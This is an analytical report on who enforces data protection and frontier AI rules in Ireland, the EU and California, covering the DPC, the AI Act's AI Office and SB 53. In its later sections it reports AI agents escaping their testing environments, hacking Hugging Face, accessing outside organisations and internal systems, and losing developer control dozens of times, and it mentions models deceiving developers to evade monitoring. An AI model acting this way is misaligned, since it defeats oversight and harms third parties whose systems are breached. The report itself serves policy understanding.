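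The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although cross-border cases rose from 350 to 414, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board takes this as a sign that national authorities now agree more. That may be right, since the earlier disputes settled many legal questions. But the figures would look the same if authorities had decided that objecting was not worth the effort.

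Ireland has imposed a large share of Europe's data protection fines. Its regulator, the DPC, fined companies €530.77 million in 2025, almost all of it in one case against TikTok, and €4.04 billion since May 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. The 2025 fines made up 46% of the EEA total of about €1.15 billion.

Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings many of the complaints against large technology companies, said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines, which would be about €24 million out of €4 billion. Under Irish law the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies usually appeal against the big ones. TikTok and LinkedIn are appealing fines of €530 million and €310 million respectively. The percentage is therefore low mostly because the courts take a long time, and it could rise sharply if the DPC wins.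 A company with no European base may not pay at all, as Clearview AI has shown, but courts can enforce fines against the Irish subsidiaries of Meta and TikTok.

Most complaints never lead to a fine. Of the 208 cross-border complaints the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in a settlement and six in a decision, as Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports. The DPC still had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report Key Findings*.

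Like Ireland's regulator, other European data protection authorities rarely issue fines. Across the EEA, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. But slow enforcement in Ireland has wider effects than in Portugal, because it affects Facebook users across Europe rather than mainly people in one country.

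### The case against Ireland, and its reply

Critics object mainly to delay. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, regulators received a complaint about how Meta used sensitive personal data. The Board later told the DPC to open a new investigation into this. The DPC challenged the order in court, arguing that the Board had no power to give it. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025, more than six and a half years after the complaint.

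Critics also doubt that the DPC wants to be strict. Noyb says the DPC has in effect not enforced the GDPR against large American companies for years. The group repeated the charge when Niamh Sweeney became one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners in 2025, because she had spent nearly eight years at Meta, including as head of public policy at Facebook Ireland. Her appointment makes it harder for the DPC to persuade other countries that it is independent, although it is not evidence that any particular case went wrong.

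The Irish authority has usually answered that these cases raise new legal questions, that companies have a right to be heard at each stage, and that a rushed decision will not survive an appeal. Luxembourg's experience supports this. In March 2026 a court there annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

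Defenders of the DPC also point out, correctly, that it has imposed more in fines than any other authority. But about a third of that total came from the Board's intervention, which added the whole €1.2 billion in the transfers case and at least €175 million in the WhatsApp case.

A better argument for the DPC is what it gets companies to do before they launch a product. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which companies show a planned service to DPC staff, who look for serious risks and recommend changes. Between 2021 and 2025, staff examined about 180 AI products and services from companies that included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches in 2024 and 2025, and 95% went ahead without delay, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026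 AI Insight Report* (2026). The 95% is hard to interpret, because staff may have caught the problems early or may have asked for little. The recommendations are not binding and the DPC does not certify that a product is lawful, as William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026) points out.

In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by European adults. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way for users to object and some technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. In December 2026 several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, according to the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized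 intelligence tools* (2026).

So the DPC can change a company's behaviour in weeks or months if it chooses to act and the company wants to avoid a dispute. But the DPC's formal cases take years, which would be too slow for frontier models because developers replace them so often.

### Why a small country may enforce too little

The problem behind the critics' suspicion about motives would exist whoever ran the DPC. Ireland has about 5.4 million of the EU's 450 million people, or 1.2%. Suppose a company's practice would cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over the EU's population, and stopping it would cause Ireland a loss of 10 units. That loss would be larger than the 1.2 units of harm that Ireland's own residents would avoid.

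| Whose costs and benefits count | Share of population | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1.2% | 1.2 | 10 | −8.8 |
| Germany, if it were the lead | about 19% | 19 | 10 | +9 |
| The whole EU | 100% | 100 | 10 | +90 |

Stopping the practice is worthwhile for the EU as a whole, but Ireland loses by it. With these numbers, Ireland would gain only if the harm exceeded 833 units. Germany would enforce in this example, but it would also ignore some harms worth preventing, because four-fifths of the benefit goes to other countries. A supervisor for the whole EU would count the full benefit, which is one argument for the AI Act's decision to supervise GPAI models centrally.

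This calculation leaves out several important factors. The DPC has a legal duty to enforce the GDPR and is independent of the Irish government, so its officials are not supposed to weigh national gains. They also care what their colleagues in other countries think of them. Fines go to the Irish treasury, so a €225 million payment could cover the cost of a case many times over.

But jobs and taxes give Ireland a reason to avoid strict decisions. A few American companies pay a large part of its corporation tax and employ many people in Dublin. If a strict decision made one of them move, the cost could be far more than 10. The government can't tell the DPC how to decide a case, but it sets the DPC's budget and appoints its commissioners. The system therefore depends on officials who will enforce the law even when their own country would be better off if they didn't, though none of this proves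 that Ireland has been lenient.

### Companies that choose their regulator

A company can to some extent choose its regulator, because the lead authority depends on where the company has its main establishment. PPC Land argues that Ireland's role resulted from deliberate corporate structuring. This seems only partly right for the older companies. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin years before the GDPR existed, and tax was a more obvious reason to go there. Companies that set up in Ireland now know which regulator they will have.

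Taking away companies' choice of regulator would create a different problem. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies move to whichever regime suits them, and fragmentation, where they face many different ones. Without a lead authority, a company that serves all of Europe could face 30 separate investigations of the same conduct. ChatGPT went from having no lead authority to having one in about a year.

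### ChatGPT moves from Rome to Dublin

OpenAI had no establishment in the EEA when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so any national authority could act. Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

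The ban worked quickly. The Garante suspended it on 11 April on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes, and within weeks the company had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened their own investigations, and the Board set up a task force to coordinate them.

OpenAI had meanwhile incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. The Garante began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. Other authorities sent their files to the DPC, but the Garante sent only the part of its case about violations it considered ongoing. It kept the part about violations it considered finished, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI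 €15 million for them and ordered a six-month publicity campaign about data protection. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and failed to report the March data breach.

OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but lost the power to decide it once OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the Board, under which a company that sets up in the EEA during an investigation benefits from the one-stop shop and the pending case goes to the new lead authority. Only a final decision settles which authority is competent, and the Garante had not yet made one in February 2024.

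The Garante replied that the opinion covered only continuing breaches. This reading was plausible because the opinion says it "mainly" concerns them. The judge took "mainly" to mean that it could also cover finished breaches. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the breaches in detail to determine which authority had jurisdiction.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis for the European Law Blog, finds the Rome court's reasoning unpersuasive. The judge explained why Italy had lost authority over the case but not how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If so, no regulator in Europe can punish what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment. The same could happen with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are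 investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. It could open an office in one member state shortly before the first fine and, on the court's reasoning, stop all the other cases.

The objection is strong, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question and might read the GDPR differently. The Garante could also appeal. When the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote about the case in March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and Italy's fine had failed on a question of jurisdiction. The emergency ban, which the Garante imposed in ten days and lifted in less than two weeks, changed the product far more than the fine did.

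### What the 2025 regulation changes

The EU has since tried to speed up cross-border cases. National authorities had been following their own procedures, so they could disagree about whether a complaint was admissible or when a company could see the file before they reached the substance. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 gives them common rules, including harmonised criteria for admitting a complaint, according to *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026). The regulation also requires the lead authority to share its view of the main issues with the others early on, so that they can disagree before it has put much time into a draft.

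Its most important change is to give the lead authority a deadline for producing a draft decision, normally 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The DPC's 24 months on the WhatsApp draft would have been within the longer limit but well over the normal one. The regulation also allows a simpler procedure for straightforward cases and lets authorities close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the person who complained doesn't object.

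The regulation has been in force since 1 January 2026, but the new procedures cover only complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes. The 53 cross-border inquiries the DPC had open at the end of 2025 will continue under the old procedures.

A deadline should help with delay, the critics' best-documented complaint, but it will do less to change the lead authority's incentives. That authority will still be in the country where the company has its main establishment, and that country will still bear most of the cost of a case that mainly benefits people elsewhere. An authority that doesn't want to confront a company can meet the deadline with a weak draft decision, and the other authorities will then have to object, as they did over WhatsApp.

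## Who enforces the EU's rules for frontier models, and why is it not the member states?

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission supervises frontier models for the whole EU through its AI Office, rather than leaving them to a lead national authority. National agencies enforce most of the Act's other rules. If one company builds a hiring tool on another company's frontier model, the Commission is responsible for the model and a national agency is responsible for the tool.

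### Who supervises what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model, can do many different tasks, and companies build products on it. An AI system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The "provider" of either is usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

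Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The EU's rules for frontier models are, in effect, the extra duties that apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and must report serious incidents.

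National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, are the main enforcers for AI systems. Article 75 of the Act reserves some systems for the AI Office, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that group. The AI Office already supervised systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2 August it has also supervised systems built by another company in the model developer's corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

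| What the company offers | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A GPAI model | The AI Office |
| A system built on a GPAI model from the same company or group | The AI Office, except in some sectors that national agencies already supervise |
| A system within a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
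| Most other systems, including those built on another company's model | National market surveillance authorities |

Lawmakers justified the change to Article 75 mainly by saying it would make supervision more coherent. The Commission already supervised the models alone, and it is hard to judge a chatbot's safeguards without examining the model behind it. Businesses that only use such a system stay under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's corporate group.

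### Why the Commission supervises the models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models and left nearly all enforcement to national authorities. Lawmakers added the model rules during negotiations. The Act's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, give expertise as the reason for having the Commission enforce those rules. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and it makes more sense to employ them in one place than to have 27 agencies compete for them. The recitals also mention the need to avoid overlapping responsibilities when one company provides both a model and the system built on it.

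Central supervision avoids two of the problems with Ireland's record on data protection, although the recitals don't mention that record. A developer can't choose its regulator by opening an office in a particular country, and the Commission has reason to consider harm across the whole EU.

Central supervision also puts enforcement in the hands of a political body. Unlike a data protection authority, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade and security, so a commissioner may have reasons unrelated to AI to go easy on an American developer. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has asked the Commission to guarantee the Office's "operational independence", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* If the AI Office chooses not to act against a model provider,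 no national authority can do so under the Act.

### From a request for documents to a ban

The duties for GPAI providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Each successive article gives it more intrusive powers than the one before.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

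If the answers aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can use Article 92 to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the office can ask for, including the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so it can't see what the testers tried. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

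Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can restrict sales of the model, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

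Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the rules, ignoring an information request, refusing access to a model or disobeying a corrective measure.

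If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. In an ordinary case, the Commission sends the provider preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has no deadline for its final decision, apart from a limitation period of five years that its own investigative steps can extend to ten.

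When the AI Office supervises a system, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. The articles on models give it no equivalent power of inspection. Its staff could therefore visit a developer's offices to investigate a chatbot, but would have to rely on requests for documents and access to investigate the underlying model.

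### The scientific panel and the AI Board

Two other bodies can influence what the AI Office does. One is the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. An alert must give reasons. It doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but it is one of the grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its own work.

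The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. The data protection board could make Ireland raise a fine, but the AI Board has no comparable power over the Commission.

### A hiring tool in Spain

Suppose that in 2028 a Dutch software company sells a program that ranks job applicants. It built the program on a GPAI model from an American developer. A Spanish supermarket chain uses the program, which repeatedly ranks women who have taken parental leave at the bottom.

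The year matters because recruitment tools are "high-risk" systems under the Act. Their providers must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep technical documentation, but the Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

One of the rejected applicants complains to the Spanish market surveillance authority. Its staff ask the Dutch company for its documentation and test results, then run the program on pairs of applications that are identical except for a gap in employment. The program marks down the applicants with gaps. The Dutch company says it never told the program to do this. The preference seems to come from the American model, and the company can't see how the developer trained it.

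Spain's authority can't demand the answer from the American developer under the rules for models, because only the Commission enforces those. But under the Act, an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can send the AI Office a reasoned request, once it has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself. The 2024 text gives the AI Office 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The Office may have the information on file, or it can send the developer a request under Article 91. Thirty days is short if the developer is slow to answer or the Office has to test the model.

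Suppose the developer had found the problem in its own tests but left it out of the documentation it must give to companies that build on its model. The AI Office could then act against the developer, while Spain's authority ordered the Dutch company to fix or withdraw the program. The authority would inform the Commission and the other member states, which would have three months to object. If anyone objected, the Commission would decide whether the Spanish measure was justified. The Dutch company could also complain to the AI Office about the developer, through a channel the Office has opened for businesses like it.

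If the developer had documented the problem properly, the AI Office might have no case against it. The basic duties for GPAI models concern documentation and copyright, and the systemic-risk duties concern large-scale harm, which one biased hiring tool would probably not cause. The Dutch company would then be responsible for a fault that it could work around, or avoid by switching models, but could not fix in the model itself.

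If the American developer had sold the hiring program itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the program. Spain's authority could still investigate the supermarket, but it would have to ask the AI Office to act to get the program changed. Under the Omnibus, the Office has up to four months only to decide whether to open a case, and it must give reasons if it declines. The supermarket could keep using the program during that time.

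### National authorities are late

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and name a single point of contact. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the European Commission of a contact point. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published a day after enforcement began, does not give a later count. It says only that effective enforcement will also depend on member states designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

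The delay has already weakened the Act. The Omnibus cites the delay in setting up national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay affects frontier models less directly, because the AI Office can investigate them without national help. But a national authority is often the first to hear about a harmful product, and a country without a working authority has nobody to refer the problem to Brussels.

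EU lawmakers also anticipated difficulties between existing authorities. An AI system inside a large social network comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the Commission enforces both against the largest companies. Yet under the Omnibus recitals, officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. They must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. In the Spanish case, an equality body using its AI Act rights to see the program's documentation would have to go through the market surveillance authority, but it could still use any powers it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

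### The code of practice

The Act's duties for model providers are broad, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies a more detailed way to meet them. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model and a framework that explains how they manage systemic risks.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

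The Commission doesn't have to assume that a company that follows the code has met its legal duties, because the Omnibus recitals say that the code has "limited legal effect" and creates no presumption of conformity. But companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, and the Commission takes commitments made under it into account when setting fines. The code also makes the AI Office's work easier, because staff can check what a signatory did against what it promised. For Meta, which hasn't signed, they first have to work out whether the company's own methods are good enough.

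### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that it had questioned roughly ten companies with the most advanced models on safety and roughly 20 others on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission's own total for both subjects was more than 30, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), though some accounts give that figure for copyright alone. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them at first, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

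In its safety requests, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models and buildings against theft, whether by people or by an AI. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after public release. It enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

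Accounts disagree on when the Commission sent the requests for information. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on requests that the Commission had already sent that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, the Monday of that week. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

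Companies had to answer the August requests, although Mätzler says the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems under Article 75, the AI Office can send the provider either a simple request, which the provider may ignore, or a formal decision. But the August requests went to providers of models, and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* has no optional version. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Companies may still get a second chance, since Euractiv reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with another before fining a company for not answering.

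In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that linked the AI Office's information requests to two summer incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests were probably the ones made in August, because Virkkunen listed the same subjects in Dublin. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not gone beyond information requests by early December.

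### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejects the claim, saying the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

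The Act's text partly supports both sides. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The Commission can also point out that providers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. At least one duty can therefore begin before release, though this doesn't prove that the others do.

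The exclusion would not help a developer whose model was already on sale when the incident happened. Even if the exclusion applies, the Commission can learn a lot, because a company that sells any frontier model in the EU has to explain how it manages that model's risks. Its answers on security and outside evaluation are likely to describe the same staff and procedures that failed during the tests. Fining a company for an escape by a model it had never released would be harder, and the EU's courts might have to decide whether the Commission can.

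### Firm action or dialogue first

Before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil society organisations asked the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". One of the organisations was SaferAI, whose policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If companies learn early that vague answers have no consequences, the Commission will find it harder to change their minds later. Touzet also thinks the AI Office, which has fewer than 150 staff, should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a serious accident. A company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon might give no visible warning before the harm occurred.

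The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This makes sense because methods for testing frontier models are new, and companies know much more about their own models than officials do. Companies may be more open about a weakness if admitting it doesn't immediately lead to a case against them. A hasty decision could also fail in court, as Luxembourg's fine on Amazon did. The Commission also has some evidence that dialogue works, since most providers of the most advanced models signed the code before anyone could fine them.

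Fear of the United States is a less respectable reason, but it may matter more. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission hasn't said that this affects its decisions on AI, but some officials in Brussels have probably thought about it.

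Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether dialogue works. Regnier says the rules have already made companies hand over information, but he declined to say what. Virkkunen said some providers received no request in August because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This may reward companies that cooperate, but it also means the public has to trust the Commission's view of what those companies told it in private.

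The record so far suggests that the Commission should make formal requests sooner than it likes to. Informal questions left some companies' copyright practices unexplained, and OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little about two serious incidents even though both had signed the code. Ireland's data protection regulator got quick results from informal pressure on Meta, but it could also take companies to court, as it did with X. The Commission can wait to impose fines until the AI Office understands the evidence and can defend its decision. It needs much less certainty to request information or access, because it can do so without alleging a breach. Each request also restarts the five-year limitation period for fines, up to an overall limit of ten years, which gives the Commission more time to fine a company later.

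## Who can enforce frontier AI rules in the United States and other countries?

Most frontier developers are American, but no US federal agency has powers over models comparable to those of the EU's AI Office. State regulators, usually attorneys general (the states' chief law officers), do most of the enforcement. California's attorney general matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state, as do 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In November 2026 the attorney general became the first state official to sue a developer over cyberattacks by its models.

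### California's law on frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

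A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about some risks before a model's release. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage.

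But SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Each company writes its own framework, and a framework that promises little is easier to follow. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of sales, compared with the 3% that the EU can impose. The Office of Emergency Services can't fine anyone, and SB 53 gives neither it nor the attorney general the right to test a model or inspect a developer's premises.

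The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

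The attack on Hugging Face in July caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it met the conditions for deception. Campaigners want a lower threshold that clearly covers such attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 also has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, according to a comparison with the EU's law summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A developer could therefore have dozens of near misses without having to report one.

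SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that developers can choose to follow instead of the state's rules. Its standards must be at least equivalent to California's, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. If a developer chooses the federal standard and breaks it, the developer also breaks California's law, and the attorney general can sue. California could therefore enforce a federal guideline that carried no penalty of its own. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and their reports on new models, because the clause covers only incident reporting.

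### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

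The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

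The investigation therefore brought out information that voluntary disclosure had not, but Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

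Bonta relied on older laws. He accuses OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law of misleading the public about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53, although a court hearing an unfair competition case can consider whether a company broke other statutes. Using the older laws spares the state from having to show that any incident met SB 53's narrow definition.

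The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately, as California courts have done in other consumer cases. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks the court to order it to test its models safely. That order could matter more than the money, because a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

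California had strong financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued about four months after the attack. Ireland's data protection regulator, which faced similar incentives, took years to produce decisions.

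Size may explain some of the difference. California has about 12% of the US population, so it has more to gain from enforcement than Ireland does. California voters also elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and by autumn many of them were alarmed about AI. But this is only one case, and it followed a widely reported scandal, so it is weaker evidence of whether a home regulator would act on a risk that only its own staff had noticed.

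Bonta's office was already preparing for this work in November 2025, when it planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A few months later, Bonta said in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that he was building an AI accountability programme while investigating sexual images made by xAI's chatbot. A few specialists can help lawyers read a company's documents, but examining the models themselves would take many more.

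### Private inspectors with a state licence

California plans to get that expertise from private organisations. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations that have the technical skill to assess AI models for safety risks and recommend what to do about them. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Auditors check whether a model or system complies with state law. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 called verification organisations "effectively super-auditors", because they would judge whether a developer went beyond the legal minimum.

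Neither system is working yet. Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to start the auditor scheme. He also asked the agency to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, a broader definition of reportable incidents, and whether to place verification organisations inside the labs and require them to check companies' safety frameworks and reports. The last request implies that the laws he had just signed don't oblige developers to let these organisations in.

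The state released the agency's recommendations on 18 November, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would change SB 53's basic approach by having the state set safety standards instead of letting companies write their own. Verification organisations would test models during training and development as well as after release, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of any verification organisation that lacked independence or expertise.

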